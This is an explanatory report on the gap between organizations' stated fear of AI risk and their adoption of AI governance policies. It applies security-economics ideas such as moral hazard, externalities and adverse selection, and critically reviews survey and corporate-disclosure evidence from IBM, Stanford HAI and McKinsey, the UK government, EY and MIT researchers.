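# Why organizations that fear AI risk still fail to adopt governance policies

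## AI governance policies and the economics of security

An organization's AI governance policies are the rules and procedures that determine who may use, buy, build or release AI, and under what conditions. For example, a bank has to decide whether its clerks can put customer files into a chatbot, and a company that trains models has to decide what would make it hold one back. Many organizations tell survey researchers that they worry about AI risk, yet have no written policies or do not enforce the rules they have.

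Organizations that fear AI risk but adopt no governance policies resemble the firms that puzzled computer security researchers around the year 2000. Those firms knew about fraud and viruses and could buy defences against both, yet stayed insecure. A small group of computer scientists and economists made progress on the problem by asking who loses money when a system fails. Most of the explanations worth applying to AI come from their work.

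### Concern, policy, control, assurance

Whether a company "has AI governance" is a muddled question, because people use the phrase for at least four things, and a company can have one of them without the others. Take a bank that lets its staff use an AI assistant to summarize loan files and draft letters. (The bank is invented, but nothing about it is exotic.)

Stated concern is what an organization says about AI risk in a survey, filing or public statement. For example, the chief risk officer might tick "very concerned" in a survey, or the lawyers might add a paragraph to the annual filing about leaked customer data and made-up figures. Stating concern takes little effort and doesn't by itself change clerks' daily work.

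An AI governance policy is a written rule on who may use, buy, build or release AI, and under what conditions. A bank's policy, for example, might let staff use an approved assistant for summaries and drafts but forbid them from pasting in account numbers. It might also require a loan officer to read any AI-drafted letter about a credit decision before staff send it to a customer.

A formal control is a procedure or technical measure that enforces the policy. The bank might give logins only to staff who have done the training, filter out anything that looks like an account number, and have the mail system hold every credit letter until a named officer approves it.

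Assurance is a check, by the bank's own staff or by outsiders, that the control works. For example, an auditor pastes in fake account numbers to see whether the filter stops them, then reviews the approval log. If the typical officer approved a two-page letter four seconds after opening it, the approval step provides almost no scrutiny, a problem that reading the policy would not reveal.

The steps need not come in this order. An IT department can block a chatbot's website before anyone has written a policy on chatbots. A policy with no control to enforce it still has some value, since some people follow rules and the bank can discipline those who don't. But each later step tends to cost more and to be more likely to reveal something unwelcome.

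In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, gave its examiners a framework with a similar breakdown for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI. The OCC (2026) separates the actions a bank permits an AI system to take, the controls that prevent other actions, the people who answer for the system, and the evidence that the controls keep working, which alone it calls "assurance". It also suggests grading AI uses by the consequences of failure, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. For example, a simple rule-following program that can start payments may be a bigger risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

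*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes what a bank might do under each heading of the framework. Before launch, the bank may document a system's intended and excluded uses, who may use it, and which data it may access. It may require a person to approve each output before anyone uses it ("human-in-the-loop"), or have a person monitor the system with a practical ability to step in ("human-on-the-loop"). These measures are optional, since the framework, as Morrison Foerster notes, contains no enforceable requirements. Banks are among the most closely supervised private firms, yet this framework leaves the choice of AI controls largely to them.

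### Deployers and developers

The invented bank is a deployer because it uses AI in its work, while the company that built the assistant is a developer. The same four steps apply to both, though the content differs. A developer's policy might state which test results would stop a release, its controls might limit who can copy the model, and assurance might mean letting outsiders repeat the tests. Some organizations are both developers and deployers. A bank might train and use its own fraud detector, for example, and the staff of AI companies use their own models in their daily work.

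The distinction between developers and deployers matters because a deployer mostly has to take the developer's word for what it has bought. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observes in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot see or control the other parts. If the supplier updates the model after a bank's auditor has tested it, the auditor's results apply only to the old version. Responsibility for these systems is still partly unsettled. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

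### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 and now under revision, is one of two documents that organizations often consult when they write AI policies. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST asks an organization to put policies in place, keep an inventory of its AI systems, and document who is responsible for what. It also asks the organization to regularly assess whether its controls work, with help from independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system.

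ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organization to establish, implement, maintain and continually improve an "AI management system" (ISO/IEC, 2023). This is roughly the set of policies, objectives and processes through which the organization runs its AI work. The standard applies to organizations of any size, whether they provide AI products or only use them.

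A firm that wants an AI policy does not have to invent one, because NIST's framework has been free to read for almost four years. By late 2026, not knowing what to write is a fairly weak excuse, though it may still hold for small firms. NIST warns that its list of actions is not a checklist, and someone has to spend time turning a general framework into rules for one office.

### Who guards the system and who pays when it fails

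The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives were at least as much to blame for insecure computers as the technical faults people usually cited, such as weak cryptography, poor firewalls and too many bugs.

That paper opens with the case of cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

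It bothered Anderson for years that American banks carried more of the loss than British banks but did not spend more on preventing it. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, credits the economist Hal Varian with explaining this in 2000 as moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they got lazy, and the banks' large security budgets bought little protection.

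A comparison of four countries cannot isolate the effect of the burden of proof, because their banking systems surely differed in other ways too. The spending figures make the comparison persuasive, since British banks spent more on security and got less, so underspending doesn't explain their results. This is also a reason to be careful about judging an organization's AI governance by its budget or by the number of policies it has on file.

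Five years later, Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) put the general claim in the form that most later work repeats: security failure is caused "at least as often by bad incentives as by bad ...", and systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers from the failure. This comparison is a judgement drawn from cases and models, and nobody had counted the failures.

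Not every missing safeguard is a mistake. Customers could end online banking fraud by going back to the branch, but Moore points out in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010) that they would be worse off, because the extra cost of banking offline would exceed the losses from fraud. The best level of insecurity is therefore above zero. Problems arise when the party choosing that level is not the one that loses from an attack. Underinvestment, in this sense, means spending less on protection than would be best for everyone the decision affects, even if the amount is best for the firm.

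### Externality, information asymmetry and adverse selection

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. The computers' owners had little reason to care. In Varian's hypothetical example, which Anderson repeats, someone might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own machine but not even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) applies the same reasoning to power companies. A long blackout costs the public far more than the company loses in sales, so a company that weighs only its own losses will protect its control systems too little.

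Externalities and moral hazard overlap, and the cash machines involve some of both. Moral hazard requires an arrangement, such as an insurance contract or a rule about who must prove what, that shifts a loss and so makes someone less careful. An externality can arise without one. For example, Amazon had no dealings with most of the people whose computers were attacking it.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more than the other about quality or risk. The standard model is the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, here with Anderson's numbers. A town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers can tell them apart. A buyer who sees even odds of getting a good car will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market, even if no seller lies. Once buyers notice, the price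 falls to $1,000.

According to Anderson and Moore, the market for secure software works much like the car market. Buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software and won't pay extra for a promise, so vendors have little reason to do the expensive work of securing it. Anderson and Moore add that in many cases the vendor doesn't know how secure the product is either. This differs from the problem in the car market because both sides lack the information, so making sellers more honest would not fix it.

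Certificates, the obvious remedy, bring in adverse selection, the tendency of a contract or certificate to attract the worst risks when quality cannot be seen. Anderson and Moore report Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those carrying a seal of approval from one large vendor. A dishonest site gains much more from a seal than an honest site with a good reputation does, and the vendor evidently did not screen out the dishonest ones.

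Who pays for assurance matters a great deal. Under the Orange Book, an older scheme for evaluating secure computer products, the government both tested the products and relied on the results. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to do the testing, so they had a reason to choose the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Disputed evaluations are likely to be worse than average, so his experience doesn't show how often the scheme failed.

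### Five possible explanations for the gap

The gap between fear of AI risk and adoption of governance policies may be partly an artefact of how people measure it. Cybersecurity has had trouble with unreliable figures. In 2009 AT&T's chief security officer told the US Congress that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year, around 7% of American GDP. Moore and Anderson call the figure implausible and note that most players in the security business have an incentive to exaggerate the harm, while victims often keep quiet about it. AI surveys could suffer from similar distortions, in either direction.

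A second possibility is that more control is unprofitable for the firm. Controls cost money and slow people down, and in a race for customers the delay can lose the firm more money than the failures would. Anderson described the software industry's habit of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational in many markets. Uncertainty can make more control unprofitable even without a race. In a model by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, a firm faces many threats and does not know which is the most likely to materialize. Its best strategy can be to protect little at first, wait for an attack to expose the weak spot, and then fix it. Moore and Anderson conclude that such uncertainty can explain underinvestment as well as externalities can. This complicates the founding claim, because the firm in the model bears its own losses.

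The third explanation is the founding claim of the economics of security, that the harm falls on others. Hospital directors and insurers choose medical records systems, but patients lose their privacy when the systems leak. If AI is like this, a firm can be sincerely worried, weigh its own costs and benefits correctly, and still do too little to protect everyone else.

Organizations may also fail to adopt governance policies because outsiders cannot verify their controls. If customers, insurers and investors cannot tell a bank with careful loan officers from one with four-second approvals, the careful bank gets no reward for the extra hours its officers spend. Sellers of good used cars face the same problem when buyers cannot judge quality, because they cannot get a higher price than sellers of bad ones.

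The last explanation is that a firm's decisions are split among people with different incentives, rather than made by a single decision-maker. The person who worries about the AI assistant may not control the budget, which may belong to someone who answers only for sales. Anderson gives the example that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because nobody gets fired for it. With incentives like these, a firm might never adopt a control even if it would pay for itself.

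These explanations are compatible, and several are probably true, but they predict different things. If the main cause is that outsiders bear the harm, firms should guard well against AI failures that hurt themselves but poorly against those that hurt the public. If the main cause is divided authority, they should guard poorly against both. If the obstacle is that controls are hard to verify, working controls should exist wherever a buyer or an insurer can inspect them.

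## What organizations say they fear and what they have in place

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 put the share of organizations without an AI policy anywhere from 2% to about two-thirds, so a single figure means little unless readers know who answered and what they were asked. The evidence that organizations fear AI risk is also mixed. Survey respondents mostly say that organizations do, but the documents that large companies publish provide much weaker evidence of it.

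### Surveys of AI policies

The most encouraging trend is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. "Responsible AI" is the usual corporate name for practices meant to keep AI systems safe, fair and reliable. HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, ran the survey with the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) says that about 500 organizations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, each represented by someone with direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. None of the answers came from China. Stanford HAI dates the results to 2025 and McKinsey dates them to 2026, so the same figure may appear under either year.

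The 11% comes from a question about the effects of responsible-AI policies, in which "Have not implemented RAI policies" was one of ten possible answers, alongside "Increased customer trust" and "Slower time-to-market". The percentages exclude anyone who chose no answer, and someone whose employer had only a partial policy could reasonably have picked "None/No significant impact" instead. The same option was on the list a year earlier, so the 13-point decline probably reflects some real change, but the 11% itself is less certain than the decline.

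McKinsey scores organizations' responsible-AI practices from 1 to 4. At level 2 an organization is still integrating those practices into its business, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Roughly nine in ten organizations in the sample seem to have some policy, but only about 30% reached level 3 in strategy, in governance, or in the control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

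These respondents were also worried, with 74% calling inaccurate output a relevant risk and 72% saying the same of cybersecurity. For nearly every risk on the list, more organizations were worried than were acting. When Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked about the main obstacles, 59% named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% named limited resources or budgets, and only 14% named a lack of executive support. The first answer is surprising given how much free guidance is available, though respondents may have meant a shortage of skilled staff rather than of policy templates.

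IBM (2025) reported that 63% of 600 organizations that had recently had a data breach either had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. The breaches occurred between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study each year, and IBM sponsors and publishes it.

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), Ponemon studied 602 organizations in 16 countries that had breaches in the following twelve months, and the share without a finished AI governance policy rose to 68%. *Policy without control* (2026), a trade-press article from ComplexDiscovery, splits that figure into 35% with no policy and 33% with one still in development. Counting policies in development would therefore reduce the share without a policy from about two-thirds to about one-third.

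The rise from 63% to 68% is weak evidence that things got worse. Chance alone could produce a five-point difference even if both groups were random samples of breached organizations, and they may well not be. A safer conclusion is that IBM's data show no sign of the sharp improvement that Stanford HAI reports. IBM also has a stake in the result because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, it sells the kinds of security products that the findings favor.

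It is also not entirely clear what the 68% measures. ComplexDiscovery describes it as the share of organizations without an AI governance policy. Cybersecurity Dive, another trade publication, reports what looks like the same figure as the share without governance processes to limit shadow AI, meaning AI that employees use without their organization's approval or knowledge. The invented bank could have a policy, such as a careful rule on AI-drafted credit letters, and still have no way of noticing that a clerk was using a different chatbot.

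IBM's 2025 study also has one of the few figures on whether organizations check that staff follow their AI policies. Among organizations with a policy, only 34% regularly audited for unsanctioned AI. This means about one in eight of all the organizations in the study had both a policy and this particular check.

At the other extreme, the accounting and consulting firm EY's September 2026 results from a survey of 202 executives at large US public companies showed that 98% had an AI policy, though EY also found that people bypass the rules. Other surveys found rates in between. PwC reports that 51% have formalized their approach to responsible AI, and the insurance broker Gallagher reports that 43% lack a framework for it.

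### What UK businesses do about a risk they take seriously

The UK government's annual cyber security survey has a better sample than most. The research company Ipsos, which runs it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, selects businesses at random and weights their answers to match UK businesses as a whole. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos questioned the person most responsible for cyber security at each of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. The survey excluded sole traders and businesses with no computers or online presence.

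Most of the survey's questions concern ordinary cyber security, so it shows how businesses treat a risk they have known about for decades. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* gives the questions' wording. Interviewers asked a random half of the businesses (1,051) "how high or low a priority is cyber security" to their directors or senior management. Of these businesses, 34% answered "very high" and 38% "fairly high", which gives the headline figure of 72%.

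Interviewers then read every business a list of six steps it might have taken in the past year to identify cyber security risks. One was a risk assessment, which 30% had done. Even if all of those businesses also called security a high priority, at least 42% of all businesses called it a high priority but did no assessment.

In a small business, the respondent is often a senior manager, so senior management is rating itself. In a large one, the respondent may be an IT manager guessing at what the directors think. One interviewee at a small firm doubted that its leaders thought about cyber security at all, and said "they just want to tell clients we are secure".

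The comparison between 72% and 30% also makes British businesses look more careless than they are. A majority, 52%, had done at least one of the six things on the list. Many technical protections were far more common than risk assessments:

| Measure | Share of UK businesses |
|---|---|
| Up-to-date malware protection | 81% |
| Firewalls covering the whole network and individual devices | 74% |
| Policy requiring strong passwords | 74% |
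| Formal policy covering cyber security risks | 36% |
| Risk assessment in the past year | 30% |
| Staff training or awareness sessions in the past year | 19% |
| Formal review of risks from immediate suppliers | 15% |

Controls are more common than formal policies in these businesses, the reverse of what one would expect if firms set rules first and then enforced them. A likely reason is that malware protection comes with the computer or from an outside IT provider, which 48% of the businesses had, while a risk assessment or training session takes staff time. An AI policy is more like a risk assessment, because someone in the business has to work out what staff are using AI for.

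The gap between concern and action is smaller in large businesses than in micro businesses, but it still exists. All of the businesses with 250 or more employees called cyber security a high priority, 89% had a formal policy, and 72% had done a risk assessment. Among micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, only 31% had a policy. However, the sample included only 155 large businesses, and only half of those answered the question about priorities.

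The 2025/2026 survey was the first in the series with a section on the use of AI. Of all businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them, and 6% were actively considering it. Ipsos asked these three groups whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" from using AI. Only 24% said yes, and another 31% had none and no plans to introduce any.

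The other large group, 38%, chose an answer that began "No – but we may implement these". DSIT and the Home Office describe these businesses as planning to introduce AI security practices within twelve months. That overstates the answer, because a manager who has never thought about the subject could truthfully choose "may".

Some of the businesses without security practices for AI had not started using it and so had less to protect, but this can't explain much of the result. Even if every "yes" came from a business that had already adopted AI, about 65% of adopters would have no such practices in place. Only about 7% of all businesses were using or considering AI and had security practices for it.

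The AI figures have two gaps. Ipsos asked about cyber security practices, so a firm with a strict rule against using AI to screen job applicants could correctly answer no. Ipsos also didn't ask these businesses how much AI risk worried them. Almost half (45%) said AI was not relevant to their organization. That may be true of a roofing company, for example, or the owner may not know that the office manager uses AI to write quotes.

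### The range of estimates

The surveys measure different things in different populations, so the rows below do not estimate the same number. They are ordered by the share without a policy, or by the closest available measure.

| Survey and respondents | What counts as being without a policy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY, 202 executives at large US public companies | No AI policy | 2% |
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey, about 500 organizations | Chose "Have not implemented RAI policies" | 11% |
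| IBM 2026, 602 organizations that had a data breach | No AI governance policy at all | 35% |
| Gallagher | No AI framework | 43% |
| PwC | Did not report a formalized approach | 49% |
| IBM 2025, 600 organizations that had a data breach | No policy, or one still in development | 63% |
| IBM 2026, the same 602 organizations | No policy, or one still in development | 68% |
| DSIT and the Home Office, UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | No AI security practices, with or without thoughts of adding them | 69% |

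A reader could cite real surveys to argue either that companies have AI policy under control (the first row) or that they need governance software (the last three rows).

### How many large companies acknowledge AI risk

Stated concern is easier to check than policy in one respect, because large companies publish a great deal about the risks they face. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers, mostly at MIT, gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company and other documents in which the companies discussed AI risks or AI governance.

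They searched the documents for AI terms and used a language model to code each matching passage against a list of 24 AI risks. The list ranges from discrimination and loss of privacy to the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI. People then checked every classification. The researchers also emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 responded.

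A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. By this low standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies still acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

Each randomly chosen company represents nine companies in that estimate, so the smaller companies dominate the result. The estimate implies that only about 35 of the 100 companies in the random sample acknowledged any AI risk, compared with 68 of the 100 largest.

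The 100 largest companies most often acknowledged the risks of discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%) and the devaluation of human creativity (25%). None acknowledged power centralization or "competitive dynamics", which means racing to build or deploy AI at the expense of safety. Only two mentioned misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people who design or use it.

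Saeri and colleagues compared these counts with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts, who had rated how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be between 2025 and 2030. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. A correlation close to 1 would mean that companies talked most about the risks the experts rated most severe. The interval is wide because there were so few risks to rank, so a weak positive relationship is still possible, but a strong one is very unlikely.

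Some of this mismatch is reasonable. A food company has little reason to warn its shareholders that AI may concentrate power, because it would neither cause that harm nor individually suffer much from it. Comparing companies by sector is fairer. Companies in sectors that the experts considered more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it. But even in sectors they considered extremely vulnerable, companies failed to acknowledge the risk in 77% of cases.

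Saeri and colleagues accept that it is debatable how much any of this reveals about fear. A company may worry about a risk and manage it well without telling its competitors, or write a paragraph about it that changes nothing. Their data also suggest that silence can mislead. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure for dealing with AI risk but only 68 acknowledged any of the risks, so at least three reported precautions without acknowledging a risk.

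The study also leaves out important companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because they were not publicly traded when the researchers drew their sample. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, and companies are changing what they publish about AI so quickly that the estimate of 62% may already be too high.

### What companies say when they do mention AI risk

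UK annual reports show most clearly how quickly companies have begun to name AI as a risk. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) analyzed 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed on UK exchanges. UK law requires companies to describe their main risks in these reports, so an omission is more significant than it would be on a website. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk was 2.8% in 2020, 9.8% in 2023, 30.4% in 2024, and 41.2% in 2025. It was 66.4% among the 339 reports from early 2026 that had been processed, although companies that publish early in the year may not be typical.

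Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to label passages and checked its labels against a person's on 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages that were about AI risk, and 82% of those it labelled as risk were correctly labelled. The true shares may therefore be somewhat lower than the published ones, but errors of that size could not produce a fifteen-fold rise. The check slightly overstates the model's accuracy because the only human annotator settled disagreements after seeing the model's answer.

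Judging by what they published, most UK listed companies did not fear AI risk in 2020, but a majority may by 2026. In 2025, 58.8% of the reports still did not mention AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate a similar share, 62%, for the world's largest companies, though the two groups differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

Strategic or competitive risk was the most common category in the 2025 reports, appearing in 27.4% of them. Much of this is presumably the fear of falling behind rivals that use AI, and that fear gives a company a reason to adopt AI faster rather than write stricter rules for it.

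Cybersecurity came second at 25.7%, and here the reports often cite phishing and fraud by outsiders who use AI. Some of the UK businesses that Ipsos interviewed had the same worry about more convincing phishing emails. The weapons and cyberattacks that Saeri and colleagues found so often in company documents also include attackers' use of AI to write malware. Rules for a company's own use of AI offer little protection against a criminal with a chatbot. A company that fears AI mainly for these reasons and has no AI policy is being less inconsistent than it looks. (The split between categories is rougher than the overall trend, since the model and the human annotator often disagreed about which categories applied.)

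Most of what the companies wrote was also vague. Jaworski and Sutton graded each passage on how specific it was. Their example of the lowest grade is a statement that AI is a fast-moving technology that may affect the business, which almost any company could write. For the highest grade, a company had to explain how the harm would happen and name concrete controls, systems or targets. An invented example would be a company that sets aside £5 million to make three high-risk AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a given date.

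In 2025, only 4.3% of all reports, or about one in ten of those that mentioned AI risk, earned the highest grade for discussing it. The scoring is a bit harsh because each report received the most common grade among its passages, so one excellent paragraph among three vague ones did not count. Still, an investor reading the typical statement of concern would learn almost nothing about whether the company had any controls.

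The pattern seems similar at American companies. Jaworski and Sutton cite Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who analyzed more than 30,000 US filings and found that mentions of AI risk had grown steeply, while descriptions of what companies were doing to reduce it had remained generic. According to Saeri and colleagues, those filings deal mainly with legal and competitive concerns. An advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has called American companies' disclosures about AI risk "uneven and inconsistent".

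Companies say even less about harm that has already happened. Jaworski and Sutton found that only seven of 9,821 UK annual reports disclosed a specific case of harm caused by AI. Yet in the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, about 8% of organizations said they had experienced an AI incident. The samples and definitions differ, and many incidents are surely too small to mention to shareholders. Even so, the difference between 8% and less than 0.1% suggests that some companies admit incidents in an anonymous survey that they leave out of their annual reports.

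## How surveys distort the gap between fear and policy

Researchers were arguing about bad survey figures in cybersecurity long before anyone surveyed companies about their AI policies. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley examined the surveys behind most estimates of cybercrime losses and concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". Much of their argument concerns average sums of money, so the verdict does not automatically apply to AI policy surveys, which mostly report shares of firms. Those shares can also be badly wrong, but usually for other reasons.

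### Why estimates of cybercrime losses were fragile

A few victims suffer most of the losses from cybercrime, much as a few households own most of the wealth. Florêncio and Herley, who both worked at Microsoft Research, model this with a Pareto distribution, in which the top fraction P of the population holds a share W of the total:

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer the power-law exponent α is to 2, the more of the total is held by a few. US household wealth fits an α of about 2.32, which gives the richest 1% about a third of the wealth. A random sample of 1,000 households includes about ten from that group, so about ten answers determine a third of the estimate. The richest 0.01% hold about 11% of the wealth, but the sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. Cybercrime losses can be even more concentrated. In a 2007 survey of phishing victims, the median loss was $200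 and the mean was $857. Florêncio and Herley calculate that with this much skew, the top 1% of victims would account for 59% of the losses.

Most people who answer a cybercrime survey have lost nothing, so very few answers are useful for estimating losses. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 identity theft survey reached 4,917 people, but only about 39 had suffered fraud involving new accounts. Another survey, of 4,000 people, seems to have based its phishing estimate on three victims.

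Nobody checks most of these answers, and researchers scale them up to a whole country. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each dollar that someone claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national estimate, and one person who claims $50,000 adds $10 billion. In 2006, the FTC threw out two implausible answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total.

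Errors of this kind don't cancel out, so average losses calculated from surveys are unreliable and can easily be several times too high. Someone who lost $1,000 can understate the loss by at most $1,000, because a loss cannot be negative, but can overstate it by any amount. An average can still come out too low if most people understate their losses, or if the sample happens to miss the few enormous ones. DSIT and the Home Office warn of the second problem in their own cost figures for UK businesses. Florêncio and Herley therefore go a bit too far when they conclude that the bias is always upward. They themselves cite a weight-loss study in which people under-reported what they ate by an average of 47%, even though the amount eaten cannot be negative either.

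### Which parts of the critique apply to AI policies

Suppose that 599 firms report losses averaging $1 million and one firm claims $600 million. That answer doubles the average, to about $2 million. Suppose a researcher also asks the same 600 firms whether they have an AI policy, and one of them falsely says yes. The share with a policy rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. Each firm can say yes only once, and a false yes can cancel a false no. One exaggerated answer therefore has little effect on a survey of policies, but the results can be badly wrong if many respondents exaggerate.

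Tiny groups are a problem here too. Stanford HAI reports that among organizations with AI incidents, the share that had three to five of them rose from 30% to 50% in a year. But only 8% of the roughly 500 organizations had any incident, and the published percentages fit a group of just 38, half of which is 19 organizations. Even in a random sample of 38, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way, so chance may account for a good part of the rise. The finding that only 18% rated their response to incidents as excellent comes from the same 38 organizations, and 18% of them is seven.

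Surveys also mislead when some groups are more likely to respond than others. Florêncio and Herley show that if victims of a rare crime are five times as likely to answer as everyone else, the survey overstates the crime rate about fivefold. Policies are more common than crimes, so the multiplier is smaller, but the error can still be large. Suppose 30% of firms have an AI policy and are twice as likely to respond as the rest, perhaps because they have someone whose job covers the subject. The survey would then find a policy at 46% of firms (60 of every 130 responses), and sending the questionnaire to more firms wouldn't correct the error.

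A survey of businesses gives a roofing company with four employees the same weight as a bank with millions of customers. If a few large users account for most of the possible harm from AI, the share of businesses with a policy is a poor guide to how much risky AI use those policies cover, even when the sample of firms is perfectly representative.

### Who gets asked

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers only firms that had data breaches exposing between 2,960 and 113,620 records, which leaves out very small and very large breaches. Ponemon acknowledged that it did not choose the firms by a scientific method, so margins of error don't apply, and that it didn't test whether the firms that declined to take part were different. It also believed that the sample leaned towards organizations with more mature privacy or security programs.

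These features of the sample could bias the results in opposite directions. A breach may indicate weak controls, which would make policies look rarer than they are. But large firms are attacked more often and are more likely to have policies. In the UK survey, DSIT and the Home Office found that 69% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of micro businesses. ComplexDiscovery says IBM's figure of 68% without a finished policy probably understates the problem among organizations in general, but accepts that the study's design cannot show whether it does.

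The survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI is more plainly biased, because all its respondents had some responsibility for AI or expertise in it. A firm where nobody has thought about AI has hardly anyone who fits that description. Only 5% of the organizations said that no business function had primary responsibility for AI governance, which would be surprisingly low for businesses in general. The AI Index chapter describes the respondents simply as "business leaders", so readers could easily miss this bias.

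EY's finding that 98% had an AI policy came from executives at large US public companies, and policy adoption can differ widely by company size. In the UK survey, in which firms of every size answered the same question, 89% of large businesses had a formal policy covering cyber security, compared with 36% of all businesses. Surveying only large firms would have overstated the overall rate by 53 points, even if every respondent told the truth. DSIT and the Home Office note that micro businesses make up 81% of UK businesses with employees and small ones another 16%, so a survey of large firms leaves out nearly all UK employers.

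Estimates of how many firms use AI at all differ even more. McKinsey's 2025 global survey on AI found that 88% of organizations regularly used it in at least one business function. Around the same time, the US Census Bureau's survey of American employers of all sizes found that about 9% used AI.

Part of that difference comes from wording, because the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. When it widened the question in late 2025 to cover any business function, the share rose to roughly 17%. That still leaves a fivefold difference, most likely because different kinds of organizations answered the surveys. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and few American employers are close to that size. The UK survey found that 21% of businesses had adopted AI, which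 is much closer to the Census Bureau's figure than to McKinsey's.

Estimates of AI use change how we should interpret the gap between fear and policy. If 88% of firms use AI, a firm without a policy is probably failing to govern AI it already uses. If the true figure is nearer 20%, many firms without a policy may have little AI use to govern, although staff may be using AI without their managers' knowledge.

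### Which firms a percentage describes

The UK survey shows how much the denominator matters. Of the businesses surveyed, 31% were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of that group had security practices for it, or about 7% of all businesses. The same answers could therefore support a headline that a quarter of businesses manage the security risks of AI or one that 93% do not.

IBM's reports are harder to interpret because the denominator changes from one chart to the next. In the 2025 report, 45% of organizations with an AI governance policy had strict approval processes for deploying AI, or about 17% of all 600 organizations. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), a trade magazine article for security professionals, compares that 45% with 38% a year later and calls the change a marked decrease, without mentioning that the first figure covers only organizations with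 policies. If the 38% has the same base, the share of all organizations with strict approvals fell from about 17% to 12%, but if it covers all 602 organizations in the 2026 study, the share more than doubled.

IBM's claim in the 2025 report that 87% of organizations had no governance policies or processes to reduce AI risk is best ignored, because it conflicts with the report's other figures. Two pages earlier, IBM reports that 37% had AI governance policies. The chart beside the 87% covers breaches involving an AI model, but the figure doesn't fit that group either. There, 32% regularly audited their models, so at most 68% can have had no process at all.

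Accounts of the 2026 report also disagree about which group the 68% without a finished AI governance policy come from. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, applies the figure only to organizations that had an AI-related incident, which would be about 126 of the 602 and would make the finding much narrower. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), applies it to all the organizations with breaches, as do Security Management and ComplexDiscovery.

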